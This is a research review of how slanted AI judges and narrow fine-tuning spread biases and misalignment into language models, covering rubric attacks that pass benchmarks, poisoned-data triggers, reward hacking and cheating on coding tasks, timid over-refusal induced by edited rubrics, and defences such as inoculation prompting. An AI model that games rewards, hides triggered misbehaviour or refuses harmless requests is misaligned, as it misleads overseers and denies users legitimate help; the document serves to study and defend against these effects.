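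After 10 of the 63 training steps, the gap between the two angles had already shrunk by 70%, but the model still preferred the sound answer in at least 92% of pairs. Once the gap is this small, a slight rotation is enough to reverse it. Narrow tuning of any kind may therefore leave a judge's other preferences easier to overturn, though Puri and Prakash haven't shown that a reversal requires the gap to shrink first. When they trained ordinary language models on the same pairs with DPO, the Llama model's preferences shifted towards harm while its activity for the two kinds of answer moved further apart.

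Compression also affects how the spill ratio should be measured. Percentages count only the pairs in which the order flipped, and ignore those in which the harmful answer's score just got closer to the other's. Relative to the polite copy, the medically trained copy's average score gap moved towards harm by 7.4 points on medical questions, 5.4 in other fields and 4.9 on open-ended questions. On this scale, the ratios are 0.73 for other fields and 0.67 for open-ended questions, so the bias spread to open-ended questions much further than the percentage-based ratio of 0.17 suggests. Some of the shift on open-ended questions may be additional compression, since the scores there were also closer together.

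### From an altered judge to a policy

Puri and Prakash didn't train a policy on their altered reward models, so they call the danger to policies "inferred rather than demonstrated". They consider it plausible because Jørgenvåg and colleagues found that rewards from a prompted judge can misalign open models after a short warm-up with supervised fine-tuning.

Their own DPO runs give some reason for doubt, because they show that a model can rank bad advice above good advice without giving misaligned answers itself. The Llama model trained directly on the harmful pairs assigned a higher probability to the harmful answer in 67–71% of test pairs, up from 25%. Yet none of the 800 answers that the DPO-trained models wrote to Betley and colleagues' questions were misaligned.

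Compression could also weaken the training signal. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a policy learns slowly when its answers receive nearly equal scores, however accurate those scores are. GRPO would largely cancel this effect because it divides by the spread of the scores.

### Judges that lean before anyone slants them

A reward model starts as a language model and keeps some of that model's values. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma. They describe an earlier comparison of two of these models, which the same developer had trained on the same preference data. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Llama-based model scored variants of "Freedom" highest and the Gemma-based model variants of "Love". Across many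 such prompts, the Llama-based models gave higher scores to words about achievement and the Gemma-based ones to words about relationships. The researchers traced the difference to the pretrained models.

This complicates the earlier suggestion to rule out the subliminal route by replacing the slanted judge with one from another model family. The new judge would differ in its other values, so a policy might change for reasons unrelated to the slant.

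Training a judge on a preference that hardly anyone would object to can also give it a broader bias. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, after removing the few examples about politics. They then scored 13,855 matched pairs of left- and right-leaning statements. Across four datasets and three model sizes, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of 12 combinations, usually by more in larger models. The lean varied by topic and reversed on taxes. Differences in wording probably explain the result for one dataset, but not for the other three. A policy trained with one of these judges might move to the left, and its developers might think that honesty had generalised to politics.

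### Rubrics that pass their benchmark

Developers can also change a judge by rewriting its rubric. They usually check the new rubric by measuring how often the judge agrees with human choices on a benchmark. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) showed that a rubric can pass this check and still shift the judge's preferences outside the benchmark. They call this effect rubric-induced preference drift.

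The researchers had an AI model repeatedly revise a judge's rubric to fix the judge's mistakes. The mistakes from the benchmark were real, but those from a second set of prompts, the target, were correct judgements that the researchers presented as mistakes. They kept only the rubrics that did at least as well as the original on held-out benchmark data, then chose the one that did worst on the target. In one test of harmlessness, the judge's accuracy rose from 68.6% to 70.6% on the benchmark and fell from 82.6% to 54.7% on the target. In a test of helpfulness, it rose from 72.8% to 73.2% on the benchmark and fell from 61.9% to 52.4% on the target. Raters who compared the rubrics without knowing which was which tended to prefer the edited ones, so reading a rubric is a poor way to detect this kind of change.

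This was a deliberate attack, and accidental drift seems to be smaller. When Ding and colleagues tuned rubrics for the benchmark alone, the changes in the same judge's accuracy on the four targets ranged from −4.7 to +2.4 percentage points.

The drift carried over to policies trained on the judge's labels. Ding and colleagues used those labels to train Llama-3-8B with DPO, then had another AI model compare its answers with those of a copy trained under the original rubric. On target prompts, the policy trained under the edited rubric won 40.2% of comparisons for helpfulness and 41.7% for harmlessness, where 50% would be a tie. When trained only on benchmark prompts, it also lost on those prompts, winning 43.1% and 33.7%. The edited rubric had preserved the judge's accuracy on these prompts, but a judge can be equally accurate under two rubrics and still reward different things.

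In one example, the edited rubric favoured brevity, and the policy gave one-word answers to questions that needed a brief explanation. In another, the rubric treated not engaging as the safest choice, and the policy refused harmless requests. Someone who saw only the policy might think it had become curt or timid in general, although the judge had rewarded exactly this behaviour.

Common safeguards helped only a little. A majority vote of three judges reduced the loss of accuracy by 0.1 to 3.7 points. Requiring good results on a second benchmark helped in three of the four tests, but did not reduce the 27.9-point loss in the fourth.

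### Good answers that carry a bias

A reward model can also learn a bias from fair labels. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a Qwen2.5-7B policy so that, when a prompt contained "can you", its good answers tended to mention "AI" and its poor ones didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the policy's answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. When two answers were otherwise similar, it chose the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time. But because the better answers tended to contain the word, in 41.2% of the resulting pairs the preferred answer mentioned "AI" and the rejected one didn't. The reverse was true in only 0.1%.

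The labels record which answer was better but not why, so a reward model trained on them learned to reward the word "AI" itself. It gave a higher score to the answer with "AI" in 76.9% of new pairs with similar content. Training the policy on these scores raised the share of its answers that mentioned AI from 19.4% to 100%. DPO on the same pairs had the same effect.

The policy's own tendencies contributed to that rise, so Hahm and colleagues also trained two models whose good answers were no more likely to mention AI. With the biased reward model, the share rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in Qwen3-4B and from 11.0% to 15.0% in Llama-3.2-3B. These smaller increases are a better estimate of the effect of the judge's bias alone.

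A bias can also grow when the judge doesn't share it. Hahm and colleagues had four independent reward models, none of which favoured the word "AI", pick the best of up to 16 answers from the original policy. The chosen answers mentioned AI more often as the number of candidates increased, because the better answers were the ones that mentioned it. The same could happen with deference if a policy's most careful answers also tend to side with the AI, since an unbiased judge would then reward siding with the AI. Hahm and colleagues deliberately created the correlation between answer quality and mentions of AI, and they say nobody knows whether it arises in ordinary training.

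### A broad judge or a broad generalisation

The three views described earlier are attempts to explain why a policy changes in ways that nobody rewarded. If the judge did reward those changes, none of the three is needed. Most of the evidence in this debate doesn't have this problem, because imitation experiments have no judge and OpenAI's graders scored only code and advice. But anyone who finds a broad shift after training with a slanted judge will have to rule out the possibility that the judge rewarded the shift itself.

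In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) distinguish cases where the reward is flawed from cases where the reward is correct but the model learns the wrong goal from it. They could not classify one of their own examples, in which InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences, gave detailed tips for stealing from a grocery store. The model may have learned to be informative on harmless questions and then done the same on harmful ones. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded such answers. Classifying the example would have required knowing what the raters preferred on harmful questions. This is easier to find out with an AI judge, because researchers can run the judge again on any answer.

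Some changes that look like generalisation are ambiguous for the same reason. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained a judge on one principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", and the resulting policy expressed less desire for power. The principle doesn't mention power, but the judge also favoured answers without such a desire, so the policy may have learned this directly from the judge's scores. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) offers better evidence of generalisation. In that study, health conversations that rewarded beneficial behaviour replaced 5% of a model's usual training data, and the model then did 3.7 percentage points better than a baseline on a test of misalignment outside health.

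A judge's biases can affect a policy only through the answers the judge scores. If every training prompt is medical, the judge never scores an answer about shutting down an AI, so a bias on that subject can't directly change the policy's answers about it. The judge's other biases can still affect how it scores medical answers, for example if it gives higher scores to those that flatter the user. The trust-the-AI judge scores answers on every topic, so it could directly reward many other traits.

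Researchers could therefore start by rating each answer from the training run for flattery, contempt for experts and opposition to oversight. They could then compare answers of similar quality that sided with the AI equally often, to see whether these traits raised the judge's scores. This test would miss the hidden traits that judges can pass on through scores, as Kim and Choi found, or through preference labels, as *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) reports.

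The KL formula gives a rough estimate of how much change the judge's scores could explain. Suppose the judge adds 0.1 for siding with the AI and, without its developers knowing, 0.03 for arguing against shutdown. With β at 0.05, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of an answer against shutdown by e^(0.03/0.05), or about 1.8. Such answers would rise from 10% to about 17% without any generalisation. If they rose to 40%, the hidden bonus could not fully explain the increase. A rise to 17% or less would prove little either way, because real training runs usually stop short of the optimum.

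A more decisive test is to train a second policy with a score whose slant is narrow by design:

score = even-handed judge's score + 0.1 if the answer sides with the AI

The bonus depends only on whether the answer sides with the AI. If training with the slanted judge produces the broad shift but training with this bonus does not, the judge's wider preferences probably caused it. If both produce it, the policy has generalised, unless its answers that side with the AI already tended to flatter users or belittle doctors. To rule that out, researchers would need to measure those habits before training.

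## Whether the shift survives a full training mix and can be confined

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers trained a model on one kind of example or reward. Commercial developers combine many kinds, so a judge's slant would be one influence among others. How much the slant matters depends on whether the rest of the training counteracts it.

Suppose the trust-the-AI judge scores 5% of the training prompts and adds 0.1 for siding with the AI. Other judges score the remaining 95% and subtract a small penalty, c, for the same thing. If the policy has a single general tendency to side with the AI, the average reward for doing so is

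0.05 × 0.1 − 0.95 × c

If c is zero, the result is still positive, so the rest of the training slows the shift but doesn't stop it. A penalty of just over 0.005 would cancel the shift. The policy could also score well with both sets of judges by siding with the AI only on prompts like those the slanted judge scores.

### Goblins outside the "Nerdy" personality

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a small, unintended slant in one reward affected a commercial product. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, mostly in metaphors. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and the words were most common in the "Nerdy" one, whose system prompt specified a playful mentor with a passion for science. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's total but contained 66.7% of "goblin"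 mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest.

A prompt that asks for playful language could explain part of that gap. But OpenAI also compared answers from RL training that mentioned goblins or gremlins with other answers to the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with these creatures higher, which nobody had intended.

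The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. The size of this spillover depends on how it is measured. Suppose the share of answers mentioning creatures doubled from 4% to 8% with the prompt and from 0.05% to 0.1% without it. The increase without the prompt would be about 0.01 times the increase with it in percentage points, but 0.94 times in log-odds. Most users would still rarely see these mentions, even though the habit had spread almost fully in relative terms.

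RL may not be the only way the habit spread. Developers sometimes reuse answers that a model wrote during RL as examples for SFT, and a later model can then pick up a judge's slant by imitating those answers. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI had retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5's training began before the company found the cause. OpenAI's account doesn't separate the effect of the reused answers from that of the reward itself.

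The case is good evidence that a habit can spread beyond the condition in which developers reward it. A company that used a slanted judge only for its medical assistant couldn't assume the slant would stay there. The case is much weaker evidence of a change of character, because the habit that spread was the one the reward had favoured. If ChatGPT's default character had become nerdier, its enthusiasm for the scientific method and its dislike of pretension should also have grown in conversations without the prompt, but OpenAI reports no measurements of either. Users' complaints that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar led to the first check for verbal tics, but the company doesn't connect those complaints with the Nerdy reward.

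### Five per cent of the training data

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, another OpenAI team tried to produce a broad shift on purpose, in a realistic training mix. They had a model generate conversations in twelve fields to test fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction, fairness and caution about irreversible harm. In one conversation, a director wants brighter lights on 620 warehouse robots, which would need a firmware update, before a visit in 50 minutes. The grading criteria favour the least risky plan that would work.

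These conversations made up 5% of the data in an RL run, and the rest was standard data. A baseline model started from the same point and trained with the same amount of computation, but only on standard data. On new conversations of the same kind, the baseline scored 0.406 and the trait-trained model scored 0.607. The trait-trained model also did better on 44 of 53 tests that other researchers or teams had built independently, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 gains and three declines were statistically significant.

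A control run shows that the reward mattered more than the conversations. The team kept the same 5% of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead. The resulting model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the trait-trained model improved significantly on seven. Changing what the grader rewards in 5% of the data can therefore have broad effects, at least when the grader scores that data on little besides the traits.

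Some of the change was extra caution. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of requests on the alignment tests and 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 13.2% and 1.5% for the baseline. But among questions that both models answered, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests. On 16 tests built from real user traffic, the gains were smaller, averaging 3.6 points.

When the 5% consisted only of health conversations, the model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests outside health, and 14 of the gains were significant. On impossible coding tasks that tempt a model to cheat, its score rose from 0.136 to 0.400. The gain of 3.7 points on the misalignment test mentioned earlier was not significant (p = 0.27).

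The training was narrow in topic, but it rewarded several virtues at once, and many of the tests measure one of them, honesty, in a different setting. A model that learned to admit when it couldn't verify a medical claim and then cheated less at coding may have applied a rewarded trait to a new topic. The researchers accept that their tests may share underlying traits with the training data, and they consider this part of their hypothesis. The health result is therefore weak evidence about whether rewarding trust in AI would change other traits.

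The team also looked for signs that good behaviour forms a single trait by comparing the scores of OpenAI's models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, on many alignment tests. The average correlation between pairs of tests was only 0.107, though still higher than expected by chance. One common factor explained 28.2% of the variation, compared with 15% to 21% expected by chance. That factor may partly reflect a model's general character, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

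Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the core experiment with open models and their own data. As in the original experiment, the trained model improved on alignment tests and in fields absent from the trait training, here after 100 steps of GRPO on GPT-OSS-20B. Two newer models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data was not good enough for those models, or that the models had less room to improve.

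### What dilution hides

The toxic persona latent, as noted earlier, responds when 5% of the data is bad, but bad examples seem to need a larger share before they visibly change a model. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in different proportions, in sets of 6,000 examples. GPT-4o became mildly misaligned when 25% of the health answers were wrong, but for insecure code the share had to reach 75%.

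A change in a model's answers may appear only with certain prompts. *Conditional misalignment* describes models trained on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' questions less than 0.4% of the time. The researchers then added a system prompt that told the model to write its answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the code examples. With this prompt, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when only 20% of the mix was insecure code.

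Another experiment trained GPT-4o on a mix of recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes that contained poison and the rest harmless. The model then gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Once a cue triggered the misbehaviour, it extended well beyond recipes. This fits a version of the persona view in which the weight of each character depends on the prompt. It also means that a slanted judge for medical prompts could produce a policy that passes general tests but changes character when a conversation contains medical cues.

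Graham and colleagues tested dilution by mixing their defensible economics answers with an equal number of generic helpful-assistant examples. The left-leaning model kept about half of its shift, which remained significant on all ten ideological subjects. The right-leaning model kept a significant shift on only two. One possible reason is that GPT-4.1 leaned slightly left to begin with. If the generic answers shared that lean, they would have contradicted the right-leaning examples but done little to counter the left-leaning ones. If so, generic data removes a stance only to the extent that it expresses a different one.

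### Blocking the spread during training

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared several ways to let a model learn a narrow behaviour without the broad one. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on harmful answers about code, law, medicine or security. The defences were:

- a KL penalty, computed on the training examples themselves
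- adding the persona vector for "evil" to the model's activity during training, so that the weights have less reason to move that way
- a system prompt that told the model it was an evil, malicious assistant
- mixing in 5% of general chat examples, chosen at random
- mixing in 5% of chat examples that misaligned models found much harder to predict than an aligned model did, leaving out refusals

The same rater scored answers to general questions and to questions from the trained field, using the same cut-offs, so the two rates give a usable spill ratio. The table shows averages over the four datasets. The ratios are calculated from these averages after subtracting the original model's rates of 0.1% and 1.3%.

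| Defence | Misaligned: general questions | Misaligned: trained field | Spill ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 0.54 |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 0.08 |
| "Evil" vector added | 0.8% | 22.8% | 0.03 |
| "Evil assistant" prompt | 11.5% | 34.6% | 0.34 |
| Random chat examples | 2.2% | 35.5% | 0.06 |
| Selected chat examples | 1.0% | 36.3% | 0.03 |

The selected examples removed about 95% of the broad misalignment and left the narrow habit intact. Each figure comes from a single run per dataset, but the differences are large. A model can evidently learn a bad habit without changing its general behaviour, as Soligo and colleagues also found.

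The KL penalty worked better here than expected from its coverage of the training prompts alone, but it also nearly halved the narrow learning. In a separate test using arithmetic symbols with swapped meanings, models with the penalty got at most 1% of answers right, compared with 30% to 38% for models with no defense. The penalty did not hurt performance when the task was answering questions in Faroese.

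Kaczér and colleagues' only test of the defences with RL was whether a small model could still learn mathematics. Without a defence, GRPO raised the model's accuracy from 66% to 91%. With the "evil" vector at the strength used in the main experiments, accuracy fell to 38%. The KL penalty reduced final accuracy by three points, and mixing in chat examples did not reduce it. It is untested whether any of these defences would stop a slanted judge from causing a broad shift.

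These methods would also be harder to target at an unknown preference. Selecting the chat examples required models that were already misaligned, and building the persona vector required someone to identify "evil" as the danger. A developer who didn't know that the judge favoured trust in AI would have no reason to choose examples that counter that preference.

### Telling the model that the behaviour is acceptable

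Anthropic's remedy for its cheating version of Claude was to ask openly for the cheating in the training prompts, a technique called inoculation prompting. This reduced broad misalignment by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's RL runs, according to *Conditional misalignment*. The result fits the persona view, since an answer the model was asked to give is poor evidence of its character.

Inoculation can fail when a later prompt resembles the one used in training. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on innocuous facts that together fit Hitler, using an inoculation prompt that told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Models trained without it gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time. With it, models from seven of ten training runs did so at most 1% of the time when they had no system prompt. But when they were given the training prompt again, the rate was almost 100%. Even an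 instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often brought the persona back. Far fewer prompts triggered the persona when the inoculation prompt was worded differently, so the result depends heavily on the wording.

The same work found an exception to the best-known control result in the insecure-code experiment, in which the model stayed aligned after training on examples where users asked for vulnerable code for teaching. GPT-4.1 trained on those examples gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect.

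*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the prompts that most strongly revive a suppressed behaviour are those whose hidden states are most similar to the training prompt's. This similarity predicted a prompt's effect better than similarity between the texts did. Li and colleagues' distance measure had worked much the same way for harmful fine-tuning without inoculation.

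RL may leave fewer such triggers, because the policy learns from its own answers and usually reasons before giving them. As described earlier, GPT-4.1 had a lower rate after training on answers close to its own, which fits this. Reasoning also seems to help. When DeepSeek-V3.1 learned to give false trivia answers from examples that included the reasoning behind them, it gave misaligned answers 3.1% of the time under the inoculation prompt. A version trained on another model's answers, written without reasoning, did so 18.4% of the time. But these experiments used SFT to imitate parts of an RL run.

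A related method applies the inoculation earlier, before the harmful fine-tuning. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), this reduced misalignment from 49% to 21% in the trained field and from 41% to 17% outside it. The rate outside the field was 84% of the rate inside it before the intervention and 81% afterwards, so the method weakened the behaviour but did little to confine it.

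If a developer knew that a judge was biased towards answers favouring AI but couldn't remove the bias, they could state it in the training prompts. That could make the policy less likely to treat such answers as its own opinion. The developer can't do this for a bias nobody has noticed, as with the goblins.

### A more settled character beforehand

Developers can also give a model character training before any harmful training begins. The model learns to express a set of traits across many situations, then trains on its own written reflections about them. After fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice, Qwen2.5-7B without character training gave severely misaligned answers to general questions 7.0% of the time, compared with 4.4% to 6.0% for eleven versions that had character training first. Good values can't be the whole explanation, because the characters included a humorous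 one, a mathematical one and a subtly malicious one. An equal amount of neutral training might also have helped, but nobody ran that control.

In Llama-3.1-8B, most characters again gave some protection, but a sarcastic one made the model far more vulnerable. Its average alignment score after training on bad advice was 66 out of 100, compared with 85 for the model without character training. The same character had been mildly protective in Qwen. Wang and colleagues found sarcasm latents among those behind bad advice in GPT-4o, so a sarcastic character may make harmful training more effective in some models.

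### Shallow shifts and entrenched ones

Emergent misalignment has proved easy to undo. Wang and colleagues retrained a GPT-4o model on secure code after 6,000 examples of insecure code had made it misaligned. After about 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, all from one ambiguous case. The same number of training steps on correct health advice left 0.5% misaligned. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so the broad misalignment was easier to remove than the habit of writing insecure code.

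Such a quick recovery suggests that the model had kept its ordinary assistant character and needed little training to return to it. The simple mixture formula doesn't easily explain this, because 120 pieces of evidence for a good character shouldn't outweigh 6,000 for a bad one unless each counts for far more. In real fine-tuning, the updates shrink once a model fits its examples, which gives the most recent training an advantage. This might help a developer who follows a slanted judge with other training. *Conditional misalignment* found that after 10,000 examples of helpful chat, the formerly misaligned GPT-4o still gave bad answers about 0.4% of the time under the coding prompt, and almost never without it.

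The beneficial-trait experiment suggests the opposite. When the models were prompted to act as a bad medical adviser, the baseline's average score on five health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell only from 0.455 to about 0.336. Prompting for careful medical advice helped both models about equally, so the trained traits hadn't made the model less responsive to instructions in general.

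The team then fine-tuned the trait-trained model on bad medical advice. Its score on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, fell by 0.31, nearly as much as the 0.35 lost by a comparison model. Outside health, on a set of general alignment questions, the comparison model lost 0.46 and the trait-trained model only 0.07. In its summary of *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, the team proposes that some personas are more deeply entrenched than others, and that RL may be a way to entrench good ones. But the comparison model in this test had no RL, so the difference might arise because long RL of any kind makes a model's existing character harder to change.

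These findings conflict less than they appear to. The misalignment that disappeared after 120 examples came from a short SFT run and went against what the model had learned in post-training, while the traits that persisted came from a full RL run and were consistent with the rest of post-training. Both results would follow if the model's usual assistant character were deeply established and departures from it were shallow, whichever training method produced them.

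Anthropic's cheating Claude is a partial counterexample, since its bad behaviour came from RL and survived a serious attempt to remove it. *Conditional misalignment* notes that ordinary safety training eliminated the misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent. The safety training had used chat-like prompts, so it seems to have worked mainly on prompts similar to its own.

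The usual assistant already recommends AI fairly readily, so a model trained to trust AI does not clearly differ from it. Later training on general chat might therefore fail to remove the learned trust, much as the generic examples removed only half of the left-leaning model's shift. To reverse it, a developer would probably need examples, in every setting where people use the model, of the assistant siding with a human expert who has the better record.
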